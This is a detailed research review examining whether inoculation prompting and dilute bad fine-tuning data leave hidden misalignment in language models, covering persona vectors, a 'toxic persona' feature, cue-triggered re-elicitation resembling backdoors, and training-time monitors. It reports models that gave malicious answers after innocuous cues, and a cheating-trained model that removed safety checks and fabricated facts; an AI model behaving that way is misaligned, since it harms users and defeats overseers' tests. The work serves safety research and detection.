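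They rely more on the longer persona vectors, which they take as evidence that inoculation amplifies misaligned representations. The length measures how far a model's activations move when a prompt asks for an evil persona. The 7% increase over the matched control could mean that the inoculated model had become more responsive to requests for misbehavior, which would fit a trait tied to the prompt. But the length doesn't measure the uncued state, and with one model per condition the increase could be noise. They also describe the inoculated model's persona vectors as lying in an "orthogonal" space, because their cosine with the uninoculated models' vectors was 0.41. But the two uninoculated models' vectors had a cosine of only 0.46 with each other.

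The compliance figures are also hard to interpret. The secure-code baseline already answered 87% of harmful requests, which leaves little room for an increase, and the two insecure-code models differed by two requests out of 150. The increase from 87% to 97% between the secure-code models is larger and deserves a follow-up, but complying with harmful requests is different from giving malicious answers to harmless ones.

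Grant and colleagues made a similar measurement with a direction that did register the trait. They ran their fine-tuned models on evil training texts without the inoculation prompts. The undefended model's activations had moved 5.7 units toward evil from the original model's. A model inoculated with three alternating prompts had moved 2.2 units, or 39% as far, and its evil score was about 32, or 34% of the undefended model's 92. The activations and answers had changed in similar proportion, so these results don't suggest that much of the trait was hidden. But this model still showed the trait openly, and the team had no harmless fine-tune to compare it with. Inoculation with a single fixed prompt lowered the evil score to 1.7, so projecting that model's activations onto the direction would have been a better test for a hidden trait.

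### Five fine-tuned models and their original

An experiment published in August 2026 is the most detailed examination so far of the internals of inoculated models. Its author fine-tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice, using identical rank-1 adapters and settings and varying only the system prompt. A fifth copy learned from correct medical advice with no added prompt. A judge model graded about 200,000 answers in total. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to 41 questions unrelated to medicine, asked without the training prompt.

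| Model | System prompt during training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, no prompt | None | 37.4% |
| Evil prompt | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% |
| Neutral facts | Three facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." | 14.3% |
| Paraphrases | 2,500 rewordings of the evil prompt | 16.7% |
| Good advice | None | 4.0% |
| Original model | No fine-tuning | 3.7% |

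The evil prompt brought misalignment down to the level of the original model. Neutral facts removed about 69% of the excess over that level, so an irrelevant prompt also suppressed the trait here, though less than the evil prompt did. Paraphrases removed only 61%, even though they all asked for malice. Keeping the wording fixed seems to matter at least as much as the meaning, which agrees with the effect of rewording that Riché and nielsrolf found. Grant and colleagues saw the same pattern with far fewer prompts: their model's evil score was 1.7 after training with one prompt, 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten. The choice of wording also matters. Dubiński and colleagues found that, in models trained to identify as Hitler, one inoculation prompt lowered misaligned answers from 11% to 6% and another lowered them to 2%.

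Lost capability does not explain why the suppressed models were safe. They all scored about 75% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as did the original model. Only the model trained on bad advice without a prompt scored lower, at 69%.

Using the simple method described earlier, the author subtracted the original model's mean activation at layer 24 from that of the openly misaligned model. Removing the resulting direction from the misaligned model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9% on the questions used for this check and made its answers slightly more coherent. Removing a random direction of the same size lowered the rate only to 21.1%. The direction therefore carries something that the misbehavior depends on, though it may also carry other effects of the same fine-tuning.

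The author first asked whether the meaning of the training prompt affects how much of the trait remains in the activations. If a relevant prompt explains the bad answers away, it should leave less of the trait there than a neutral fact that suppresses the behavior equally well. The author found no such effect in a regression across the three suppressed models that controlled for behavioral suppression and answer length. On a scale where 1 is the full distance from the misaligned model to the original, the estimated effect of meaning was −0.007 on eight standard questions, with a 95% interval from −0.052 to 0.039. The estimates on two larger question sets were 0.004 and 0.007, with narrower intervals.

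This result is weak evidence against the simplest version of explaining away. The comparison includes only one kind of meaningless prompt. It also relies on a direction that largely represents medical fine-tuning, and there is no obvious reason a prompt's meaning would affect that part of the direction.

### The harmless model shifted further

The next table shows how far each model's activations had moved along the direction with no training prompt. The original model is at 0 and the openly misaligned model at 1 on the first scale. On the second, the good-advice model is at 0. (The published figures run the other way, so the evil-prompt model's 0.29 appears there as 0.714.)

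| Model | Misaligned answers | Shift, with the original model as 0 | Shift, with the good-advice model as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice, no prompt | 37.4% | 1 | 1 |
| Evil prompt | 3.6% | 0.29 | −0.84 |
| Neutral facts | 14.3% | 0.41 | −0.52 |
| Paraphrases | 16.7% | 0.49 | −0.32 |
| Good advice | 4.0% | 0.61 | 0 |

The evil-prompt model's uncued shift is no evidence that misalignment leaked, because harmless training produced a shift more than twice as large. On the first scale, the evil-prompt model's activations have moved 29% of the way to open misalignment, though its answers are no more misaligned than the original model's. The good-advice model, which was taught nothing harmful, has moved 61% of the way. Most of what this direction measures must therefore be an effect of learning to answer medical questions. The harmless extreme-sports training of Nghiem and colleagues moved two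 of their models about as far.

The shift doesn't rule out leakage either. The good-advice model was trained without a cue, so it may be a misleading reference, as it was for model Y in the earlier worked example.

The other two suppressed models, neutral-fact and paraphrase, show that this worry is justified. They gave misaligned answers about four times as often as the original, so the trait had plainly leaked into their behavior, yet they shifted less than the good-advice model. If the comparison can't detect leakage that is visible in the answers, a negative score for the evil-prompt model can't rule out a weaker leak.

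A better control would be a model trained on good medical advice with the evil prompt above every example, much as Kosaraju and Muramalla trained one of their models on secure code. If the control also shifted by 0.29 without the prompt, the original evil-prompt model would have no excess shift to explain. If the control shifted by 0.15, about half of the original model's 0.29 shift might come from the trait.

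### Restoring the training prompt

The case that inoculation leaves something behind depends on how activations shift when the training prompt is restored. The author measured the shift again with each model's own training prompt, this time subtracting the activations of a reference model given the same prompt, because any system prompt changes activations.

| Model | Shift without prompt, from the original | Shift with prompt, from the original | Shift with prompt, from the good-advice model |
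|---|---|---|---|
| Evil prompt | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Neutral facts | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Paraphrases | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

When their prompts were restored, all three models were about halfway between the good-advice model and the openly misaligned one. This comparison is fairer than the one without a prompt because the good-advice model also shows its medical habits. Training on bad advice changed how the three models process a cued prompt, beyond what medical training alone would do, and much of that change disappeared when the prompt was removed.

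The narrow skill, giving bad medical advice, also depended on the prompt. The author gave the models held-out medical questions, and a judge scored from 0 to 1 how closely each answer matched the kind of bad advice in the training data. The openly misaligned model scored 0.765. The evil-prompt model scored 0.048 without its prompt, about the same as the original model, and 0.787 with it. Tan and colleagues had reported that inoculated models keep the narrow task they were trained on, but this model kept the skill and showed it only with the prompt.

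The neutral-fact model's score rose from 0.473 to 0.772, and the paraphrase model's from 0.292 to 0.762. Without its prompt, the neutral-fact model kept roughly 60% of the narrow habit but only 31% of the excess broad misalignment. This fits the idea that an irrelevant prompt suppresses by-products first. The paraphrase model doesn't show the same gap.

The published results for the evil-prompt model don't include the original model's score when it is asked to be malicious, and that request might by itself lead it to give bad medical advice. The judge looked for the particular kind of bad advice in the data, so the prompt alone is less likely to explain a score as high as 0.787. This is much less of a concern for the neutral-fact model, because a sentence about mosquitoes is unlikely to lead a model to recommend dangerous treatments.

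### The same prompts on an untrained model

For broad misalignment, the author did run this comparison, and it changes the conclusion. The figures below come from the eight standard questions.

| Model and system prompt | Fine-tuned model | Original model, same prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evil-prompt model, evil prompt | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Evil-prompt model, opposite of the evil prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |
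| Neutral-fact model, its own facts | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| Neutral-fact model, opposite fact | 22.9% | 0.0% |

The evil-prompt model gave no misaligned answers to these questions without a prompt, and its rate rose to 36.8% with the added sentence. The same sentence also makes the original model, which never saw any of the bad advice, misbehave slightly more often, so the rise may not be hidden misalignment coming back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, report a similar rise in inoculated Qwen2.5-7B models, from 1.2% to 48.1%, and they also tested the original model for comparison.

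In the equation above, $\Delta_{\text{cued}}$ for the evil prompt is 36.8 − 39.7 = −2.9 points. In the answers to these questions, training added no malice under the prompt, which is what explaining away predicts. However, the model does seem to have learned to give bad medical advice and tied it to the prompt. This could also explain why restoring the prompt moved activations so far without making the answers any worse than the original model's. The extra movement may represent the bad medical advice more than a malicious character.

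For the neutral facts, $\Delta_{\text{cued}}$ is 22.4 points, while the model's uncued rate on the same questions is 0.4%. Even if training caused all of that 0.4%, less than 2% of the change carried over to uncued answers. The model learned the trait and tied it to its prompt, much like a backdoor. The eight questions also understate how far the trait spread, because the same model gave 14.3% misaligned answers to the larger set of 41. A tester who relied on the standard eight would have missed most of that leakage, even though it was visible in the model's answers to other questions.

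The neutral-fact model also misbehaved after new factual sentences. It gave 23.8% misaligned answers after "The Sahara desert was once entirely green" and between 17.3% and 23.3% after three other short facts. A fact about continental drift, three times as long as the training prompts, led to 24.5%. The original model gave no misaligned answers after any of these facts, in roughly 700 to 800 attempts each. An instruction to use complete sentences led the neutral-fact model to give only 0.3% misaligned answers, so the author suspects that it responds to statements of fact in general, though a single instruction is weak evidence. The evil-prompt model gave at most 0.3% misaligned answers after two of the new facts.

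This matters to a developer choosing between the two kinds of prompt. Telling the evil-prompt model to be evil gives an attacker nothing they couldn't get by telling the original model the same thing. But many deployed system prompts contain facts, such as today's date or the customer's subscription, and any of these might trigger the trait in the neutral-fact model.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a related case, in which developers try to confine bad behavior to an invented "quarantine" token. Before the model was trained on risky advice, all four prompts tested gave the same low rates of misalignment, at most 2%. After that training, every prompt containing the token raised the rate. As with the mosquitoes, a negated version of the training prompt often still brought out the behavior. Since these prompts could not have accounted for the bad behavior before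 training, their later effect must come from training.

The August experiment tested one 14-billion-parameter model on one data set with one type of adapter. A model with stronger refusal training might give far fewer than 39.7% misaligned answers when told to be evil. Training with the evil prompt would then have more malice to add, and the prompt's advantage over neutral facts might shrink. The "no prompt" label is also slightly inaccurate, since Qwen's chat software inserts a default system prompt.

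Before training began, the author registered two analyses, one of the effect of prompt meaning on answers to the eight questions and one comparing the results with the original model under the same prompts. The author added the unseen facts and the measurements of activations and medical advice with the prompt restored only after the first results answered a narrower question than intended. The strongest evidence for a retained trait is therefore exploratory, although the comparison with the original model, which limits that evidence, was planned.

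The author also added the misalignment direction back in increasing amounts to test whether the suppressed models were closer to misbehaving than their answers suggested. All the suppressed models became incoherent before close to 50% of their answers were misaligned, so the experiment could not show whether the evil-prompt model's remaining shift of 0.29 makes it easier to misalign.

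## Do internal measures register a trait before behavioral tests do?

Internal measures often register a trait before the usual behavioral tests do. When only a small share of the training data is bad, a model's activations can change measurably while its answers still pass those tests. But where researchers also tried more sensitive behavioral tests, those often detected a change too. A gap between activations and answers may therefore reflect an insensitive test rather than a hidden trait.

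Most of the relevant experiments involve no deliberate cue. Researchers instead vary how much of a trait they train, either by mixing bad answers with good ones or by testing a model repeatedly during training. A lightly trained model resembles a cue-trained model on uncued prompts, because its answers show no sign of the trait but its activations may have shifted. The comparison is loose, since the trait is merely too weak to appear in a lightly trained model's answers, whereas a cue-trained model may have a strong trait that appears only with the cue. For cue-trained models, these experiments mainly show how large a shift ordinary behavioral tests can miss.

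### A feature that rises at 5% bad data

In an early result from June 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o, splitting them into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most in openly misaligned, fine-tuned versions of the model, then steered with each one. Adding the most effective feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. They called it the "toxic persona" feature because it responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona.

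They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad answers. With 5% bad answers (300 examples), the feature was already substantially more active for both insecure code and subtly wrong health advice, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code.

A few bad examples can be enough because each one pushes the model to activate the persona a little more during training, even when most of the other examples push the opposite way. When the team added the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o, without any fine-tuning, the model's loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice.

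A model could become somewhat more callous on every question and still score 0%, because Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if a grader rated it 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of malice. They deliberately made their grader stricter than the one Betley and colleagues had used. The average rating, or the probability of a fixed malicious answer, might also have changed at 5%.

Results on a broader set of 179 prompts give some support for this. As the share of insecure code in the training data grew, vulnerable code was the first kind of misbehavior to become more common than in a model trained only on secure code. The training data taught insecure coding directly and malice only as a by-product, so a test for malice was a late indicator of what the model had learned.

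The team also chose the toxic persona feature using models it already knew to be misaligned. Several satire and sarcasm features also controlled misalignment, but their activity tracked the share of bad data less reliably, and for some it did not rise with that share. Without the misalignment questions, an auditor could still have ranked features by how much their activity rose on the fine-tuning examples, a ranking in which the toxic persona came 58th. The auditor might well have found it, but only after interpreting dozens of other features and recognizing this one as important.

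### Where another test found the misbehavior

In the same study, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at programming tasks. The model scored 0% on the usual misalignment questions, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained without cheating. Three other behavioral tests then found clear differences that those questions had missed. The cheating model more often gave confident answers that required tools it didn't have, removed safety checks when they got in the way of a goal, and made up facts about events after its training data ended.

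So the feature was a useful warning, but anyone who tested for deception could already see the misbehavior. The feature was also an imperfect guide to that misbehavior. Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona increased the sabotage and the made-up facts, but not the false confidence about missing tools.

The team took a GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct health advice. After 35 small training steps, only 0.5% of its answers to broad questions were misaligned. The toxic persona feature had become less active but had not returned to its original level, and the model was still more likely to write insecure code than one retrained on secure code. The feature thus remained partly active in a model that kept some of the trait, even though the broad questions barely detected it. This is a single comparison, so it is unclear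 whether one caused the other.

Internal measures can also miss behavior that tests detect. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers and code, it became slightly incoherent within 5 to 10 steps and gave some misaligned answers. One version, trained on harmless Python functions, gave them 2% of the time. The toxic persona feature was not very active in these models, so a tester who relied on it alone would have missed the misaligned answers. These answers were mostly less malicious, and they nearly disappeared when the team excluded incoherent models, so they probably had a different cause.

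### A dose study on two Llama models

A small experiment from 2026 repeated the dose design on open models, with a different internal measure. Its author fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B on medical advice, of which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% was bad. The author ran the same prompts through each model and through a model trained only on good advice, and measured the cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) between their activations at layer 12. This distance was 28% of its full-dose value at a 5% dose and 45% at a 10% dose.

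The answers changed much later. On about 400 open-ended questions, judge models flagged a meaningful share of answers only at the full dose. The author then had Claude search for better questions over many rounds. The most revealing ones offered a fixed set of options, raised the stakes, or gave the model an excuse to relax its standards, such as a safeguard that supposedly made a risky choice acceptable. With these questions, flagged answers appeared at a 50% dose.

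| Model and bad data | Internal change at | Misaligned answers from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 5% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, health advice | 5% | 25% |
| Llama, health advice, original questions | 5% | 100% |
| Llama, health advice, improved questions | 5% | 50% |

The last two rows describe the same models. Changing only the questions halved the dose at which misalignment became visible, so at least that part of the gap came from the test. The improved questions may not be the best possible either, since an existing set of deception questions from Betley and colleagues exposed misalignment more clearly on the 8-billion-parameter model.

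The internal evidence here is weaker than the toxic persona result because cosine distance shows only that two models' activations point in different directions, not whether the difference represents a trait. It also doesn't show that the 5% model moved toward the fully trained one. Showing that would require projecting the 5% model's shift onto the difference between the fully bad and fully good models.

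Random variation in training would also put some distance between two models trained on the same good advice with different seeds, and the author doesn't report how much. For small shifts, cosine distance is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, and the squares of unrelated shifts add up, so the distance due to seeds can be subtracted from the total. If two good-advice models were 0.20 apart, on a scale where the full-dose distance is 1, the bad advice would account for $0.28 - 0.20 = 0.08$ at the 5% dose and $1 - 0.20 = 0.80$ at the full dose. The low-dose model would then have only 10% of the full effect instead of 28%. If the two good-advice models were 0.28 apart, the bad advice would have no measured effect at the 5% dose.

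At a 10% dose, the same correction gives $0.25/0.80$, or about 31%. A fixed amount of seed variation can't explain the rise between the two doses, so some of the drift probably comes from the bad advice. But it would take a few more good-advice models to support the claim that activations reveal poisoning at 5%. Even a real shift of this size would not imply a separate hidden trait, because a judge would also miss the effect of low doses if the relationship between shifts and answers were S-shaped, as sketched earlier.

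### Monitoring a model as it trains

Nghiem and colleagues tested more directly whether an internal measure gives advance warning. Every 10 training steps, they measured how far a model had moved along seven trait directions, such as honesty and power-seeking. They used runs on four data sets to fit a regression that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from those movements. Their monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

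They then tried it on 468 checkpoints from training on three other data sets. It missed 4 of the 217 checkpoints that were dangerous by the behavioral test and flagged 5 of the 251 that were safe. It was very accurate but gave almost no advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioral test crossed 6% in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. The average lead was 0.4 steps and the median was zero.

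The short lead is weak evidence that activations and answers change together, because the monitor's regression learned to reproduce the result of the behavioral test. A perfect version would have a lead of zero, even if the activations had started to change long before the answers did. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, which is consistent with an earlier internal change.

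The behavioral test also dates the onset of misalignment imprecisely. The model answered 72 questions once at each checkpoint, so it usually took five misaligned answers to exceed the 6% threshold. If all 72 answers are usable, a model with a true misalignment rate of 8% would give four or fewer misaligned answers, and pass as safe, about 31% of the time. A model with a true rate of 4% would fail about 16% of the time. If the internal and behavioral measures detect misalignment only one or two checkpoints apart, the gap could easily be due to chance, whichever comes first.

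A lower alarm threshold might give more warning, but it would be hard to validate. In cross-validation on the runs used for fitting, the monitor missed 8.4% of checkpoints whose rate of misaligned answers was above 6%, and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the others. When Nghiem and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1%, the monitor missed 14.9% and wrongly flagged 17.6%. At that threshold, one misaligned answer out of 72 is enough to label a checkpoint as dangerous, so some of the extra errors may come from the behavioral test rather than the monitor. Hidden traits would fall in this range, where neither the monitor nor the test is reliable.

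Changing the rank of the LoRA adapter also varies how much a model learns. In the fine-tuned Qwen models, 10% of answers were misaligned with rank 16 and none with rank 4, yet activations drifted in almost the same direction at both ranks, with cosines of at least 0.95. The rank-4 models may have a weak version of the same trait, but direction alone is poor evidence of this because, in Llama, harmless training on mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved activations in indistinguishable directions and differed only in the size of the movement.

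The size of an activation shift can also mislead. Over 626 steps of harmless instruction training, the models stayed below 6% misaligned answers, but an alarm based only on movement along the main axis of drift flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Someone who saw only the activations might have mistaken this for an early warning of misalignment. Using all seven directions helps when the training is of the kind the monitor was fitted on. In the extreme-sports comparison described earlier, Llama drifted far during harmless training, but the monitor still predicted a rate of 3.4%, compared with 16.3% after dangerous training.

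The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. It measures change from the starting point, so it never raised an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues did not test backdoors, so we don't know how well this approach would work on a cue-trained model given prompts without the cue.

### Reorganization without refusals

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (June 2026), Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues reported what looks like a large internal change with no change in behavior. They treated the last-token activations of 250 prompts at a time as a cloud of points and used persistent homology to describe the cloud's shape. This method connects all points closer together than some distance, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and disappear. They compared these records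 between checkpoints to measure how fast the shape was changing.

The team fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on helpful answers, harmless answers or a mixture. In every model, most of the reorganization happened early in training. The three base models, which had no earlier instruction training, refused only about 2% to 3% of harmful prompts throughout. The fourth model, Phi-3, had already learned to follow instructions, and its refusal rate rose to between 8% and 40%.

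The team measured refusals on 60 prompts, so 2% to 3% means one or two refusals. The base models' next-token probabilities, a finer measure of behavior, did shift during training. Malhotra and colleagues found that in four of nine runs, the activations and these probabilities changed fastest at the same checkpoint. In the other five, the activations changed fastest one checkpoint (five steps) earlier. Most of the apparent gap between the model's internals and its behavior therefore came from using refusals to measure behavior.

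The early reorganization also seems to depend little on what the models were learning. In three models, the team repeated the training with three seeds and could not distinguish the helpful, harmless and mixed runs during the early burst (p-values from 0.92 to 0.998). Differences between the types of training emerged later and were mainly differences in amount. This looks much more like an ordinary effect of fine-tuning than a hidden tendency to refuse.

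Persistent homology can also miss hidden traits because it depends only on the distances between points. If fine-tuning added the same "evil" vector to the activations on every prompt, all the points would move together, the distances between them would not change, and the measure would stay at zero. This is the simplest form of representational leakage, and the measure could miss it while registering many changes unrelated to the trait.

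### When behavior keeps pace

The strongest evidence against a general gap comes from *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, July 2026), a study of how training a model for a task affects its existing dispositions. The researchers trained four chat models on mathematics or programming, using several methods. For each of seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and power-seeking, they measured how far apart the activations on positive and negative examples were after training, relative to the original model.

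Changes in this separation correlated with changes in behavior. The correlations had absolute values from 0.57 for a preference for coordinating with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. Squared, these values mean that the internal change accounts statistically for about a third to nine tenths of the variation in behavior.

The behavioral tests were probably an important reason. For six of the seven concepts, Elcock and colleagues compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of sampling free text. The sycophancy test, for example, has 3,975 questions. Such a test has no sampling noise, and a small shift can change the preferred answer on the many questions where the model was nearly undecided. The exception was refusal, which the team measured from written answers to 400 harmful requests, but even there the correlation was 0.81.

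These correlations don't rule out a hidden shift in a particular model. They largely reflect the contrast between training methods that changed both the model's internals and its behavior a lot and methods that changed both little. A model with a modest internal change and no behavioral change could still fit that pattern. The separation between two groups of examples is also different from the position of a neutral prompt along a trait direction, because the separation can change while the average position stays the same, and vice versa.

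In some of the study's runs, behaviors such as sycophancy changed early and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving further from the original model. The later movement may have been specific to the task, or the model may have been producing similar answers in a different way. The researchers did only one training run per setting, so it's hard to say more. Still, when they measured behavior finely, it mostly changed along with the activations, though nobody had tied a trait to a cue in these models.

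### Hidden trait or blunt test?

When a model's activations have shifted but its answers seem free of the trait, the next step should usually be a better behavioral test. The tester can compute the probabilities the model assigns to fixed bad answers, ask about the narrow behavior in the training data as well as general malice, and draw many more samples. Running the same tests on a matched control, ideally with several seeds, shows how much of any change would occur without the trait.

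| Activations on uncued prompts | Sensitive behavioral tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift no more than in the control or between seeds | Same as the control | Ordinary effect of fine-tuning |
| Shift further than the control along the trait direction | Show more of the trait than the control | A weak trait that the first test was too blunt to find |
| Shift further than the control along the trait direction | Same as the control | Possibly a hidden trait |

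The cheating version of GPT-4o belongs in the middle row, since tests for deception detected what the misalignment questions did not. The early burst in the persistent-homology study most likely belongs in the top row. The low-dose GPT-4o models and, with less certainty, the low-dose Llama models could belong in either of the lower rows, because nobody has reported whether malicious answers became more probable at a 5% dose.

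None of these experiments clearly belongs in the bottom row. A researcher who found a model that did would still have to show that the shift can affect behavior, for instance with the steering comparison described earlier. For a cue-trained model, a more natural test is to bring back the cue or something like it. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can return this way even after developers have diluted the bad data so much that ordinary questions reveal no misalignment, so a model that passes sensitive uncued tests still needs to be tested with the cue.

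## What does a hidden shift predict?

If fine-tuning has shifted a model's activations on uncued prompts while its answers still look normal, the shift might predict three effects. The trait might return when a prompt resembles the training context, a smaller push than before might make the model misbehave, or the model might relearn the trait quickly from a little more bad data. Researchers have seen all of these effects in fine-tuned models, but rarely in connection with a shift on uncued prompts. Most of the experiments measured activations under other prompts, studied models that misbehaved openly, or recorded only answers.

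### Misalignment that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues studied three ways of keeping harmful data from making a model broadly misaligned: diluting the data with harmless examples, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation. They asked the fine-tuned models eight standard questions, first as usual and then with some reminder of the harmful data.

The simplest experiment used a training set of 6,000 recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was normal. The reminder was a change of subject, so that "How do I make a quick buck?" became a question about the maritime industry. For models trained on insecure code, the reminder was an instruction in the system prompt to write the answer as a Python string.

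| Training | Reminder | Misaligned, ordinary questions | Misaligned, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisoned fish dishes (GPT-4o) | Sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| Harmless chat with 20% insecure code (GPT-4o) | Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Harmless chat with 20% insecure code (GPT-4.1) | Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chat examples (GPT-4o) | Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
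| Insecure code with an inoculation prompt (GPT-4.1) | Various system prompts | Near 0% | Up to 31% |

Later harmless training came closest to removing the trait. It left a misalignment rate of 0.41%, or about ten answers out of 2,400, and most of the misalignment came from two of the eight questions. Diluting the insecure code with other data did much less. In GPT-4o, the rate with the reminder was 25.0% when insecure code made up 90% of the data and 22.3% when it made up 20%. At both proportions, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions.

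Dubiński and colleagues found that a cue brought back some misalignment even when insecure code made up only 5% of the training data. At the same share, Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's toxic persona feature was more active, although the model scored 0% for misalignment. Perhaps such models have both a hidden shift and a trait that a cue can bring out. But Wang and colleagues mixed the insecure code with secure code, while Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with chat data, and neither team measured both the feature's activity and the response to a cue in the same model.

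For inoculation, the most informative evidence comes from harmless prompts that recall the training prompt. Researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a "malicious, evil assistant" system prompt. The copies later gave misaligned answers under system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 didn't, and neither did copies trained on secure code. The secure-code copies were trained without an inoculation prompt, so they aren't a fully matched control, but these comparisons show that the harmless prompts alone can't explain the misaligned answers.

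Another experiment would be a good place to test whether uncued shifts matter. Researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography and 3,000 harmless examples, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." This kept nine of the copies from adopting the persona when there was no system prompt. With the prompt restored, the copies called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Under the related prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across copies.

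These copies differed only in their random seeds. If an uncued shift predicts how easily a trait returns, the shift should differ between the susceptible copies and the others. Dubiński and colleagues had no access to GPT-4.1's activations, but someone could repeat the experiment on an open model. The team's tests included the unusual formatting instruction that accompanied the Hitler answers in training. That instruction is also a cue, so the uncued prompts would have to omit it.

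The training data can partly predict how much misalignment the cue brings out, even without activation measurements. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Restoring the inoculation prompt led to 11.6% misaligned answers on the standard questions when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself under that prompt, and 21.6% when another model had written them. Training sets whose answers were less probable under the model being trained also led to more misalignment when the cue was present. This fits the idea that a model has less to learn when the prompt already elicits the training answers. Training a model on its own answers isn't a dependable fix, since it didn't help Qwen3-32B.

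Any measure based on activations should therefore do better than this simpler one. It should also help with the hard practical problem that testers can't easily guess the cues. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculated traits also appear in response to prompts that negate the inoculation prompt, copy its structure, share a striking word with it or mention the subject of the training data. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, prompts that resembled the training prompts brought misalignment back even without the special token. The neutral-fact model described earlier misbehaved after factual sentences that weren't in its training data.

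### Which prompts bring a trait back

Kwon and colleagues found that a model's activations help identify such prompts. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters against misalignment, using five sets of bad advice and the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Then they tried many system prompts, from "You give bad advice" to ordinary requests for honesty. For each, they sampled 50 answers per question and counted the misaligned ones.

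They also measured how closely each system prompt $t$ reproduced the model's state during training. The reference $\mu$ is the mean activation at the last prompt token over all the inoculated training examples. The score is the average cosine between $\mu$ and the activation that the fine-tuned model computes when $t$ precedes a question $q$:

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\!\left(h^{\text{ft}}(t, q),\, \mu\right).$$

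The questions in $Q$ were different from the ones used to count misaligned answers, so shared subject matter can't explain a match between the two measures.

The team repeated the experiment with a harmless trait. It trained models on answers in a foreign language and in capital letters, with the prompt "You always capitalize your responses." The table gives the rank correlation between each similarity measure and how often the trait returned. Text similarity compares the text of the test prompt and the inoculation prompt, using a separate model that represents sentences by their meaning.

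| Suppressed trait | Model size | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity may do badly on capital letters because an instruction not to use them is worded much like the inoculation prompt, even though the model evidently represents the two differently.

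Kwon and colleagues used the layer with the highest correlation, which favors activation similarity over the text measure, since the text measure has no layers to choose from. According to a figure caption, they searched over layers using a held-out set of prompts, which would limit the bias if the main correlations came from other prompts. Either way, the choice of layer could explain only part of activation similarity's lead for misalignment and hardly any of its lead for capital letters.

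The capitalization result is also weak because the chosen layers, 27 and 47, are the last in their models, where the activation almost determines the first token of the answer. Measuring the activation there is close to observing whether the model starts its answer with a capital letter. The misalignment results come from layers 16 and 32, which leave the model much more computation to do before it answers.

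It is also unclear how much of the misalignment result depends on training. A prompt such as "You give bad advice" resembles the inoculation prompt and might make the original model misbehave too. The correlations use the inoculated model's total rate of misalignment. Subtracting the original model's rate under the same prompt would show whether similarity predicts what training added. Computing the similarities in the original model would also help. If they predicted the cues equally well, testers could use that model's representations to find risky prompts before fine-tuning.

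Even a perfect version of this measure wouldn't show what an uncued shift does. Suppose the second of two inoculated models is closer to its training state on every prompt, by the same amount. The prompts would rank the same in both models, so the correlation within each could be 0.89 even if the second model misbehaved far more often. Kwon and colleagues computed correlations within each model and averaged them, so their results concern differences between prompts. The empty system prompt contributes one point to each model's correlation.

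To learn whether uncued shifts predict re-elicitation, researchers would have to compare many cue-trained models. For each, they would measure how far activations on uncued prompts exceed those of a matched control, and how much misalignment returns under a fixed set of cues. The August experiment on inoculated models has something like both measurements, but it lacks the right control and covers too few models to establish a pattern. Its evil-prompt model shifted less on uncued prompts than its neutral-fact model, and training had also added less misalignment when its prompt was present.

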